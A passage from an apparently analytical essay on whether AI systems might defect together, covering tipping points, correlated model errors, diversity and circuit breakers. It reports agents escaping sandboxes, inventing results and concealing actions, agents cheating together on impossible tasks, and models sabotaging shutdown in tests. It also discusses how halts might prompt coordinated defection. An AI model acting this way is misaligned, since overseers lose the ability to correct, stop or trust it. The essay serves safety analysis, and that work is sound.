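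A follow-up, *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), shows more sharply how much depends on the pair of options. It tested groups built from four open-weight models. In groups of DeepSeek agents, a committed 3% could move everyone from one word to another, but moving them back took more than 63%. A group that resisted a direct push could sometimes be led through a third word, although fewer than 10% of such detours needed less total effort than the direct route. In 66–84% of the cases where a direct change was possible, the committed agents could stop early and the group would still switch, so a brief disturbance can have a permanent result.

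The work behind these discouraging findings also contains the best evidence for forecasting. Flint and colleagues could predict the tipping points of large groups with equations. The equations sort agents by what they remember and calculate how each encounter changes an agent's memory, based on how a single copy of the language model responds in each memory state. Readings of one model could therefore be combined into a forecast for the group, provided they covered its responses to everything it might have seen, and not only its behaviour before it had seen anything. Humans may be predictable in a similar way. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites controlled experiments by Andreoni and colleagues in which measurable features of a population predicted its tipping point.

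A researcher can check all 64 possible full memories of an agent that chooses between two words and remembers three rounds. But an agent that has spent a day reading documents, code and other agents' messages can be in more states than anyone could list.

A word game is also limited evidence about real defection. The agents had no overseers, and neither word was harmful, whereas a real defection would have to get past whatever makes a model refuse. The prompt in the 2026 experiments had each agent advise a player, which made it less likely to trigger the model's safety training. All the agents in a group ran on the same model, and the planted ones never changed their choice of word.

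The planted agents also influence the others one encounter at a time, whereas a shared shock such as a crisis reaches everyone at once. Granovetter's threshold equation illustrates what such a shock could do. Without a shock, a large population whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25% and a standard deviation of 10 points settles with fewer than 1% of its members defecting. If a shock lowers every threshold by three points, the figure rises to just under 3%. If it lowers them by four points, nearly everyone defects, so a developer who had tested only a three-point shock would have been falsely reassured.

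### Warning signs before an abrupt change

Ecologists face a similar problem with lakes and fisheries that seem stable and then collapse. In *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009), Marten Scheffer and colleagues explained that many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. This slowing could warn of a collapse, and an observer can detect it without understanding how the system works.

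The simplest version of the mathematics follows a disturbance $x$ from one step to the next:

$$x_{t+1} = \lambda x_t + \text{noise}.$$

The number $\lambda$ is the fraction of a disturbance that survives each step. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, then $x$ has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{1 - \lambda^2},$$

which grows without limit as $\lambda$ approaches 1. So an observer looks for two signs: swings that get wider, and values that increasingly resemble the ones just before them.

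The same idea applies to threshold populations, where $\lambda$ is the slope of Granovetter's curve $F$ where the population has settled. In the example with an average threshold of 25%, about 21% of a small disturbance survives each step. If the average drifts down to 22%, about 61% survives and the variance grows by half. The population tips when the average falls below roughly 21.4%. A slow decline in the average would therefore raise both measures while only a few systems were defecting.

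With 20 observations from each state, an observer would often miss the trace, because the difference between 21% and 61% is only about 1.4 times its standard error. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) objected that people who proposed such indicators rarely worked out how often they would fail. They calculated the error rates of the common indicators and found them severe even under favourable assumptions. In a related paper on what they called the prosecutor's fallacy, they warned against testing indicators on historical records chosen because they ended in a collapse. Some systems collapse by chance, and the run of bad luck can look like a warning even though no tipping point was near. The review *Early warning signals* (2013) also cites work on "silent catastrophes", ecological models that collapse with no such signal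 beforehand.

AI systems could easily be silent in this sense. A sudden shock that lowers every threshold by four points pushes the population past its tipping point with no gradual approach. Identical copies, which share one threshold, give even less warning. If that threshold drifts from 30% down to 5%, any disturbance below it still disappears in one step, so recovery never slows. And if no system defects in normal times, there are no fluctuations to measure.

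Jones and colleagues suggest a method that might help with the last of these problems. During deployment, a developer could keep estimating the highest probability of bad behaviour among the prompts actually arriving. That estimate can change before any failures are observed, and it follows shifts in the inputs. It would still give little warning of a sudden shock.

### What forecasters could still deliver

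A dated forecast of joint failure looks out of reach for now, but two more modest products don't depend on one.

To rank systems by susceptibility, developers and regulators could put each model through the same simulated emergencies and vary how many other systems appeared to be defecting (none, one, a tenth or half). The results would roughly show each model's threshold, and a model that joined in when it saw one defector would rank above a model that didn't join in when it saw fifty. The ranking could be useful even if every estimated probability was wrong by a similar factor. Jones and colleagues tested a comparable use of their forecasts, deciding which of two models to spend a budget on when searching for harmful prompts. The forecasts picked the right model 63% of the time, against 54% for always picking the more frequent winner, but 79% of the time when the true probabilities differed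 by more than a factor of 100. Such rankings can separate very risky models from fairly safe ones, but shouldn't be used to choose between models with similar risk. As with all such tests, a model may also recognise that the emergency is simulated.

Forecasters can also name conditions that make joint failure more likely, many of which can be checked without access to a model's internals. An inspector can find out how many systems run on one model, whether one system can write to anything the others read, and whether people could still do the work if the systems stopped. The July attack suggests also checking for tasks that can't be finished honestly. The word games suggest repeating these checks whenever a developer replaces the model, since a new model can have different tipping points.

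Together, such findings support conditional statements. One that would have applied in early July is that persistent agents given impossible tasks and write access to a shared service are likely to find each other and cheat together. This statement includes no date or probability, but it would still have been a good reason to check what the agents could reach before restarting the tests.

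## Would a more diverse population of AI systems fail together less often?

Running AI systems on several models from different developers, rather than all on the same one, would probably make it less likely that they all fail at once, since a flaw in one model need not affect the others. But the risk would fall by much less than you would expect from the number of models, because separately built systems tend to fail in the same cases. Using several models could also make it easier for a small failure to spread.

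Engineers have studied part of this problem since the 1970s, when some proposed N-version programming. In this method, separate teams each write a version of the same critical program, all the versions run together, and the system uses the majority's answer. The method's history is a good guide to what diversity can achieve.

### Why separately written programs fail on the same inputs

Suppose each version of a program fails on one input in 100. If two versions fail independently, both will fail on one input in 10,000. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains why this estimate is too optimistic, even when the teams writing the versions never communicate.

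They imagined all the programs that a large population of programmers might write to the same specification. For each input $x$, let $\theta(x)$ be the share of those programs that fail on it. Most inputs are easy, so $\theta$ is close to zero, but a few are hard and defeat many programmers. A version picked at random fails with probability $p$, the average of $\theta$ over the inputs that arrive in use. On any one input, two versions picked independently both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over all inputs, that gives

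$$P(\text{both fail}) = \mathbb{E}[\theta(X)^2] = p^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta(X)).$$

Independence would give only $p^2$. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, which is rarely true of anything.

Suppose 2% of inputs cause half of all versions to fail and the other 98% cause no failures. The average failure rate is 1%, so if failures were independent, two versions chosen at random would fail together on 0.01% of inputs. They actually fail together on 2% × ½ × ½, or 0.5%, which is 50 times as often.

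Voting doesn't help in this example. Each version has a 50% chance of failing on a hard input, and so does a majority of three versions or of 101. The voting system therefore fails on 1% of inputs, the same as a single version. If 60% of versions failed on each hard input, adding more versions would make the system worse, because the majority would be more likely to be wrong.

Eckhardt and Lee's main example is milder. No input causes more than 10% of versions to fail, and the average version fails on 2 in 10,000 inputs. If versions failed independently, five would be enough to get the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion, but under Eckhardt and Lee's model it takes seventeen.

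The equation also applies to AI systems if $x$ is a situation and $\theta(x)$ is the share of models that would defect in it. The worked example then matches the hypothetical group of 1,000 systems that fail only on crisis days. Adding more models of the same general kind leaves those days as dangerous as before.

Adding models of a different kind might not. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extended the theory to versions that teams build by deliberately different methods, and found that this lowers the chance of joint failure. If method A has difficulty $\theta_A$ and method B has $\theta_B$, a version of each will fail together with probability

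$$p_A \, p_B + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B).$$

The covariance can be negative. If A's versions fail half the time on one 2% of inputs and B's do so on a different 2%, each version still has a failure rate of 1%, but an A version and a B version never fail together, which is better than independence. But the two methods have to produce versions that tend to fail on different inputs, and small changes in method don't seem to achieve this. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce the faults behind correlated failures.

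### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program for a simple missile-defence system that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random test cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

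Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. Eight programs failed at once on two of the tests.

Some of the shared faults were easy to understand afterwards. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in mathematics but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Working at different universities and having more experience did little to prevent shared faults. The preliminary analysis found that every shared fault involved programs from both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer in the group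 shared several faults with others.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment had measured a casual classroom process, with too little testing and too small a problem, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment that published failure rates, and that none of the UCLA experiments had tested for independence. A NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities did test for independence and also rejected it. Knight and Leveson added that their critics' specifications prescribed algorithms and intermediate results in such detail that the versions had little room to differ.

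The reply also contains a result rather favourable to N-version programming. In the original experiment, the average single program failed about 700 times per million tests, while the average group of three voting programs failed about 40 times. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed roughly once. Diversity therefore removed about 94% of the failures, compared with the 99.8% expected under independence. Knight and Leveson objected to trusting the method for the failure rates of one in a billion that regulators ask of airliners, but they didn't claim it was useless.

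The same pattern may hold for programs that AI systems write. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students, using 23 models and three programming languages. Groups of three programs were again more reliable, on average, than single programs.

Testing can't make us certain that systems fail independently. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify the assumption of independence for extremely reliable software. Joint failures become too rare to count when people most want to rule them out, and the same would be true of joint defections.

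Knight and Leveson suggested one reason so many of the surviving faults were shared. Testing may catch unusual mistakes but miss common ones, because whoever writes the tests is likely to have the same misconceptions as whoever wrote the program. If so, a growing proportion of the remaining faults will be shared as programs improve.

### How often do language models make the same mistake?

Language models seem to follow this pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate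 models with no obvious connection. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them.

Comparing models with random choice makes them look more alike than they are, because some wrong answers are common among models and humans alike. This matters less for safety than it might seem because, as Knight and Leveson pointed out, programs failing on the same input are a problem for a system's operator whatever the cause.

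Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy, since two models that are nearly always right will agree a lot whatever their flaws. Their measure is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how much two models agree and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how much two independent models of the same accuracy would. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one with models in its group from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more alike their mistakes became. Harder questions explained little of the trend, which was stronger among models that developers had trained to follow instructions.

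Nine models also judged other models' written answers. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% to 41%). In general, judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. So a company that has one model check a different model's work may still have a checker that misses the same errors.

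How much is each extra model worth? If every pair of models has the same error correlation $\rho$, and their errors are about the same size, then averaging $N$ of them is as good as averaging

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) put $\rho$ at 0.59 for small models making rough numerical estimates. Thirty estimates from different models are then worth 1.65 independent ones, and no number of models could be worth more than 1.7. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than the others. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 among the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, which makes the three of them worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Among human forecasters the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

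Averages over pairs can also hide how often all the models fail together, which matters most here. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 frontier models on 480 questions. All 15 were wrong on 3.3% of them, about 30 times the 0.11% that a standard statistical model predicted from the average correlation between pairs. The gap remained when the comparison included only one model from each provider. The factor of 30 is rough, because it rests on just 16 questions and a mistake in the answer key would make every model look wrong at once. But Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts such a gap if a few questions are hard for nearly every model.

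*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared models on 62 tasks and found that most made very similar errors, with an average correlation of 0.90. Claude and Gemini were exceptions, with errors that correlated at only 0.12 with each other and below 0.20 with the rest. Yet in the forecasting study, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74. Two models that seem independent on one kind of task can evidently be much more alike on another, so a low correlation in ordinary work is weak evidence about what the pair would do in a war.

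Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a measure of diversity that carries over from one task to another. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and ran them through ordinary compression software. If two models' answers compress unusually well together, the models share habits of construction, whether or not they are making the same point. Tieman and Markou corrected for simple similarities, such as how often each character appears, and then looked at how the models did on ten unrelated sets of test questions. The most diverse pairs had about half the excess joint error of the least diverse (0.086 against 0.167, on a scale where 0 is chance). The usual measure, which compares what the answers mean, showed no such difference. The relationship is modest, and it doesn't prove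 that making two models more different would make them fail together less, but the measure could help someone choose a second model without waiting for a serious failure to compare them.

### Why rival developers' models resemble one another

*Three Ceilings* (2026) cites an audit by Kuai and colleagues that attributes the resemblance to shared training text, shared alignment methods, and distillation, which means training one model on another's output. Shared training text is hard to avoid because developers collect much of their text from the same internet. If a popular alignment method has a weakness, every model that relies on it could have that weakness too.

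Distillation is the most direct of the three, and it can pass on traits that nobody can see in the text. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues made one model tend to name owls as its favourite animal, then had it write long lists of numbers. They filtered the lists and used them to train another copy of the original model, which began to favour owls too. A tendency to give harmful answers could pass between models in the same way. The effect generally disappeared when the two models were built on different base models, the raw models that developers turn into finished products.

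If a company's AI systems all descend from one base model and some of them learn from the others' output, an unwanted disposition could spread to all of them, and people who read the training data might find nothing wrong with it. A rival's model usually has a different base, so it is much less likely to pick up a disposition that readers can't see in the data. It can still pick up any behaviour that is visible in the text it learns from.

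### Does misbehaviour cross company lines?

Wrong answers in a legal quiz are only indirect evidence about defection. A system can defect without making a mistake, and the questions two models get wrong may have little to do with when they would act against their users.

Better evidence comes from METR, which assessed the risks of AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *METR's Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came out in May 2026, according to *The Decoder's After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The accompanying list, *METR's Documented AI Agent Incidents*, has 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. Some agents escaped the environment they were supposed to work in, and others invented results. In 25 cases the agent both exceeded its task and concealed something, and in five it took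 steps that might have fooled the user even on a closer look. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased its logs.

The 44 cases can't be used to rank the developers. Of these, 18 come from METR's own tests, 21 from Anthropic's system cards, three from an OpenAI blog post, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. Anthropic's large share may only mean that it publishes more, and METR warns that companies might have missed or withheld much worse incidents. The list does show that this sort of behaviour isn't limited to one developer, so replacing one company's agents with another's would not get rid of it.

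The list of 44 incidents doesn't show whether agents from different companies would misbehave together. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, it provides some information about the average of $\theta$ but almost none about its variance. The incidents could come from agents that go wrong at unrelated moments, or from agents that share a trigger none of them has encountered yet. The July attack on Hugging Face doesn't answer the question either, because both models involved were OpenAI's. To find out, researchers could adapt Knight and Leveson's experiment with programs by giving agents from several developers the same impossible tasks and unguarded passwords, then counting how often the agents misbehave in the same situations.

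### When variety helps a defection spread

Knight and Leveson's programs couldn't see one another fail. Some AI systems can, and then variety has a second effect, which may be harmful.

Suppose 100 identical systems each have a threshold of 10, meaning that each defects once ten others have. If one defects by accident, no others follow. But if a shared shock lowers every threshold by 10, each system will defect even if no others have, so all 100 will defect at once.

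In a varied population, with five systems at each threshold from 1 to 20, the average threshold is almost the same, but one accidental defector is now enough to bring in the five systems with a threshold of 1. These six defectors bring in everything with a threshold up to 6, for a total of 31, and the rest join at the next step. The shock is milder at first, making only 50 systems defect directly. The other 50 hold out unless they can see what has happened.

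| | Systems can't observe one another | Systems can observe one another |
|---|---|---|
| Identical, one accident | 1 defects | 1 defects |
| Identical, shared shock | 100 defect | 100 defect |
| Varied, one accident | 1 defects | 100 defect |
| Varied, shared shock | 50 defect | 100 defect |

In this example, variety helps only if the systems are also kept apart. Variety compares even less well under a slightly weaker shock that lowers every threshold by nine, because 45 of the varied systems defect and none of the identical ones do.

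Other kinds of variety limit cascades better. Suppose 50 systems have a threshold of 10 and the other 50 have a threshold of 80. One accidental defection has no effect. The original shock makes the first 50 defect and lowers the threshold of the others to 70. Fifty defections are too few to reach that threshold, so the cascade stops halfway even though every system can see all the others.

But adding a third model can lead the remaining systems to defect too. Suppose a model with a threshold of 55 replaces 25 of the more resistant systems. The shock lowers its threshold to 45, so these 25 systems follow the first 50. That makes 75 defectors, which is more than the 70 needed to bring in the last group. Adding a third supplier has therefore increased defection from half the systems to all of them, even though the new model was fairly resistant.

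Nobody has shown that AI agents join a defection simply because others have, so real systems may not have thresholds like these. If they do, an operator who wants some models to stop a defection from spreading has to know roughly where each model's threshold lies. Measuring error correlation won't reveal this, because two models can make quite different mistakes in an exam and still start defecting at the same point. The operator would need tests in which researchers vary how many other systems appear to be defecting. Choosing the right diversity therefore takes some of the same measurements as forecasting, even though diversity is usually counted as a safeguard that works without it.

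Keeping systems from communicating takes less knowledge. A company that runs two models can stop each from reading the other's messages without knowing anything about their thresholds for defecting.

### What diversity costs

Using more kinds of model raises the chance that at least one is dangerous but lowers the chance that all of them are. Suppose each model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, independently of the others. With five models in use, the chance that at least one is dangerous is 41%, and the chance that all five are is one in 100,000. With a single model everywhere, both chances are 10%. Flaws in real models are correlated, which moves both of the five-model figures closer to 10%.

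The case for diversity depends on how many systems it takes to cause a catastrophe. Diversity is very beneficial if society can survive the loss of any one model but not of all of them, but it makes things worse if one defecting system could do irreversible harm by itself. Security is similar, because five models mean five sets of weights and software to protect, and a thief who wants a powerful model needs only one of them to be badly guarded.

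Diversity can also lower quality, because the models whose errors differ most from those of the best models are often weaker. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied AI judges that pick the better of two answers. The errors of frontier judges from different providers correlated at 0.42, about the same as the errors of different Gemini models. The correlation was only 0.07 between frontier judges and judges built on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. But letting weaker models vote can make the result less accurate. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the correct answer 98.4% of the time, but the models that were wrong mostly chose the same wrong answer, which often won the vote.

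For safety, it is better to use a second model to check the first than to give it a vote. In the 1980s, Swedish State Railways used two separately written programs to control signals around Gothenburg. If their results differed, the signals turned red, so nobody had to know which program was right. This arrangement misses an error only if both programs make the same one, so even a fairly weak second model can help if its errors are different from the first model's.

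Letting any monitor stop the work increases false alarms. If three monitors each object to 1% of harmless actions, together they could block up to 3% of them. The system also needs a safe fallback for when the monitors disagree. Trains can wait at a red light, but an aircraft can't stop in flight, and Eckhardt and Lee assumed that many critical systems would have no safe state to fall back on.

Diversity also faces economic obstacles. N versions of a program used to cost about N times as much as one, as *Shape of Code's Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out, and language models have made extra programs much cheaper. But frontier models themselves are still expensive. Only a few companies can afford to train them, and customers have reason to choose whichever is best. A hospital that chose the second-best model for the sake of diversity would bear the whole disadvantage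 of using a worse model, while most of the benefit, a less uniform economy, would go to other people.

Even customers who choose different models may not get much variety. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms picked a language model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms' rankings had been unrelated. Some of those applicants were presumably weak candidates whom any sensible firm would turn down, but the result shows that choosing different suppliers can add little independence.

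A company doesn't have to diversify everything, though. Knight and Leveson expected that few projects could afford to duplicate all their software, and that engineers would duplicate only the functions whose failure would do the most damage. Among AI systems, the monitor is a strong candidate. A company could run most of its work on one model and monitor it with another developer's model that has a different base model and no access to the channels the working agents use to communicate. This takes one extra model, and the benefit doesn't depend on which models the rest of the economy uses.

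## Can a circuit breaker stop a cascade nobody predicted?

A monitor built on a different model helps only if its alarms lead to action. With a circuit breaker, the action follows by rule, so nobody has to argue about it while agents are defecting. A breaker can stop a cascade that nobody predicted, provided that the cascade affects something people are measuring and grows more slowly than they respond. If every system defects in the same minute, a breaker can only limit how long they have. (In AI research, "circuit breaker" is also the name of a training method that disrupts a model's internal representations of harmful output.)

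### The race between growth and delay

A circuit breaker has four parts: a measured quantity, a limit, an action to take when the quantity crosses the limit, and a rule for restarting. In a household fuse box, the breaker measures electric current, opens a switch when the current crosses the limit, and stays off until a person resets it. It works the same way whether the surge comes from a faulty kettle or a lightning strike, so it doesn't need a forecast. But it does have to detect the fault, and a breaker on the kitchen circuit won't detect one in the attic.

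A circuit breaker for a company's AI agents might trip when more than five of them try to reach a forbidden server within an hour. It could then cut off every agent's tools until a named person approves an explanation of what went wrong.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten agents have defected and the number doubles every two hours. There will be 40 defectors after four hours and about 41,000 after a day. Let $L$ be the breaker's limit, $d$ the doubling time, and $D$ the time people need to notice that the number has crossed the limit, decide what to do and do it. When everything stops, the number of defectors is

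$$N = L \times 2^{D/d}.$$

If defection doubles every two hours, a one-hour delay makes $N$ about 1.4 times the limit. In July, OpenAI's responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the alert, a delay that would make $N$ nearly seven times the limit. Some misconduct goes on for much longer. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in its filing for a stock-market listing that four of its models had reached real computer systems during safety tests, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. Those models weren't recruiting others, but at the same two-hour rate, defection would double five times in ten hours.

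A lower limit can make up for a slow response. If defection doubles every two hours, cutting the limit from ten agents to one helps as much as responding 6.6 hours faster. If it doubles every ten minutes, the same cut makes up for only 33 minutes, and no committee could meet in time.

The message board in July grew more slowly than the invented example. The number of agents posting was doubling in just under six hours early on, and growth slowed after that. But most of the agents on the board joined the attack within a day. A breaker would have had days to trip if it counted agents on the board, but only hours if it counted attackers.

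### Halting a falling stock market

On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell 22.6%. The Brady Commission, which President Reagan appointed to investigate, recommended circuit breakers covering shares, futures and options together, because traders who can't sell in one market may sell in another. In 1988, the New York Stock Exchange adopted rules that stopped trading for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points and for two hours if it fell 400.

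The breaker didn't trip until October 27, 1997. The exchange had raised the limits to 350 and 550 points, but share prices had risen even faster, so 350 points was a fall of only about 4.5%. The original 250-point limit had been a fall of roughly 12%. Trading stopped for half an hour. After it resumed, the Dow took about 25 minutes to fall the remaining 200 points to the second limit, which closed the market for the day. The exchanges later set the limits as percentages. A limit of five suspicious agents could become obsolete in the same way once a company runs a hundred times as many agents.

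Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7%, stops again at 13%, and ends for the day at 20%. The index reached the 7% limit on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, but never reached the 13% limit, although it closed 12% down on March 16. An industry working group reviewed the four halts in 2021 and concluded that the breaker had worked as intended. The halts didn't reverse the falls, and nobody knows how far prices would have dropped without them.

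The main worry about market circuit breakers is that an approaching halt speeds up selling, because people who want to sell know they soon won't be able to. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows that it can happen without panic. In the paper's model, investors who have borrowed to buy shares reduce their holdings before a closure that could trap them. Their selling lowers prices, makes them more volatile and brings the halt closer.

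China's experience seems to fit this model. On January 4, 2016, it introduced a breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Prices hit both limits the first day and again on January 7, when the market was open for only about 15 minutes of trading. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening and blamed the magnet effect. Because the two limits were so close together, the first halt was a clear warning that the market was about to close. But Chinese shares kept falling for weeks after the regulator removed the breaker, so it can't have caused all the selling.

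The working group that reviewed March 2020 found no significant magnet effect in the US. But three of the four halts came within about six minutes of the opening bell, which left traders little time to rush to sell before a halt, so the finding is less reassuring than it seems. The US limits are also further apart, and that spacing may matter more than whether a market has a breaker at all.

### When a power grid has seconds to respond

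An electricity grid has to balance supply and demand from second to second. In Britain, the grid's frequency is normally about 50 hertz, and it falls when demand exceeds supply. If it falls to 48.8 hertz, relays automatically disconnect some customers so that the rest keep their power.

On August 9, 2019, lightning struck a transmission line north of London. Within about 90 seconds, the grid lost roughly 1,900 megawatts of generation, including much of an offshore wind farm and a gas-fired power station. That was nearly twice the operator's automatic reserve. Relays then disconnected more than a million customers, who accounted for about 5% of demand. The grid's frequency returned to normal in about five minutes, and everyone had power again within an hour.

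This is a strong example of a breaker stopping a cascade that nobody predicted. The relays responded to frequency alone, so nobody needed to know why the generators had failed. The longest disruption came from a different set of breakers, the protective systems that shut down some electric trains when the frequency dropped. A number of those trains couldn't restart until a technician arrived, so rail delays continued into the next day.

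Spain and Portugal also used automatic disconnection, but it did not prevent the blackout of April 28, 2025. Voltage rose too high, and power plants disconnected to protect their own equipment. Many of them had been helping to hold the voltage down, so it rose further and more plants disconnected. Relays cut off customers when the frequency fell, but by then the grid was collapsing, and removing demand tends to push voltage up. Nearly the whole peninsula was without power about half a minute after the first large losses of generation.

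The relays worked as designed, but they measured a quantity that changed too late, and their action was a poor remedy for the original fault. The power plants' own protection was worse, because each plant's sensible response to high voltage made things harder for its neighbours. AI systems could cause the same problem if companies set breakers independently. For example, a bank's fraud-detection agents might halt whenever payments look strange, and a retailer's purchasing agents might halt whenever payments fail. Each rule is reasonable, but together they could spread a shutdown through companies whose agents were behaving well.

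### How a promise to suspend withdrawals can prevent a bank run

*Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) describes a circuit breaker that works without ever tripping. A bank lends for the long term but lets depositors withdraw at any time. Suppose 100 people each deposit \$1. The bank's investments return \$1.50 per dollar if held to the end but only \$1 if sold early. The bank promises \$1.10 to anyone who withdraws early, and 25 of the depositors will actually need their money early.

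If only those 25 withdraw, the bank pays out \$27.50 and invests the other \$72.50, which grows to \$108.75. The 75 patient depositors get \$1.45 each. But if all 100 demand their money early, the bank owes \$110 and can raise only \$100, so the last people in the queue get nothing. Anyone who expects a run should therefore join it, even if they don't need the money.

Now suppose the bank promises to stop paying after the 25th withdrawal. The remaining \$72.50 is safe, and a patient depositor who waits will get \$1.45 whatever the others do. Nobody gains by running, so there is no run and the bank never has to suspend payments.

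The promise works less well if the bank doesn't know how many people will need their money. If the number varies between 20 and 40, the 26th withdrawal could be the start of a run or part of an ordinary busy day, and a suspension would hurt people who need cash. The promise may also not be credible. *Bank Runs and Institutions* (Ennis and Keister, 2009) showed that a government facing a run may prefer to keep paying depositors in need. If depositors expect this, a run becomes worthwhile again.

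American money-market funds, which investors treat much like bank accounts, show how a badly designed halt can cause the rush it is meant to prevent. From 2016, a fund could restrict withdrawals once its easily sold assets fell below 30% of the total. Li, Li and colleagues found in *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions* (2021) that in March 2020 investors withdrew money faster from funds close to that threshold. In 2023, regulators removed the link between the threshold and withdrawal restrictions.

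Whether a circuit breaker calms a population or makes it act sooner depends mostly on whether its members gain or risk losing by waiting. In Diamond and Dybvig's bank, depositors who wait end up with more money than those who withdraw early, whereas investors who waited in a money-market fund risked being unable to get their money at all.

### Could a halt trigger the defection?

An AI system might treat a halt as a signal to defect. Suppose several influence-seeking systems of the kind Christiano described have been cooperating because people could correct them. A company finds a problem in one, switches it off, and announces that it will inspect the others over the coming week. Before the announcement, the others had a reason to wait for a better opportunity to defect. Now they may never get one, so the partial halt has changed the incentives of all of them at once.

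This danger applies only to systems that choose their actions partly by predicting what people will do to them. A system that is only malfunctioning won't speed up because a halt is coming. The July agents showed little sign of making such predictions, and no experiment seems to have tested whether agents behave worse when they learn that a shutdown is coming.

Designers can still lower the risk with little effort. A company can halt every copy of a suspect model at once, so that no copy learns it is about to be halted. It can also ensure that nothing a system does in its last few minutes is both quick and irreversible, so that a last-minute defection gains little. Keeping the limit secret would remove the known threshold that systems might race towards. But a secret limit can't reassure anyone, and much of the value of Diamond and Dybvig's promise comes from depositors knowing about it.

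A halt can cause problems even among well-behaved systems. When one provider's model stops, its customers may move their work to another provider's model, which then receives many unfamiliar tasks at once. If AI monitors run on the halted model, people also can no longer see what the remaining agents are doing. A circuit breaker for AI therefore needs both a way to stop models and a plan for who takes over their work.

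### Do AI systems comply with shutdown?

In 2025, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research tested compliance directly in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*. They gave models simple problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Several models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to complete the work, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. In the most extreme case, this happened in 97% of runs. The rate depended heavily on the wording of the instructions and where they appeared.

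Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) argued that the models were confused about which instruction mattered more. The models they tested stopped resisting shutdown when told explicitly that it took priority over finishing the problems. This is evidence against explaining the behaviour by a drive for self-preservation. It is less reassuring for someone designing a circuit breaker, because deployed agents often have conflicting instructions and the breaker has to stop them anyway.

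These models are now old, and newer ones can be more persistent. In an account of a long-running internal model, OpenAI reported that previous models stopped and returned to the user when they hit the limits of their environment, while the new one often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside those limits. A blocked connection may have worked as a stop signal for the older models, but it doesn't for a model like this.

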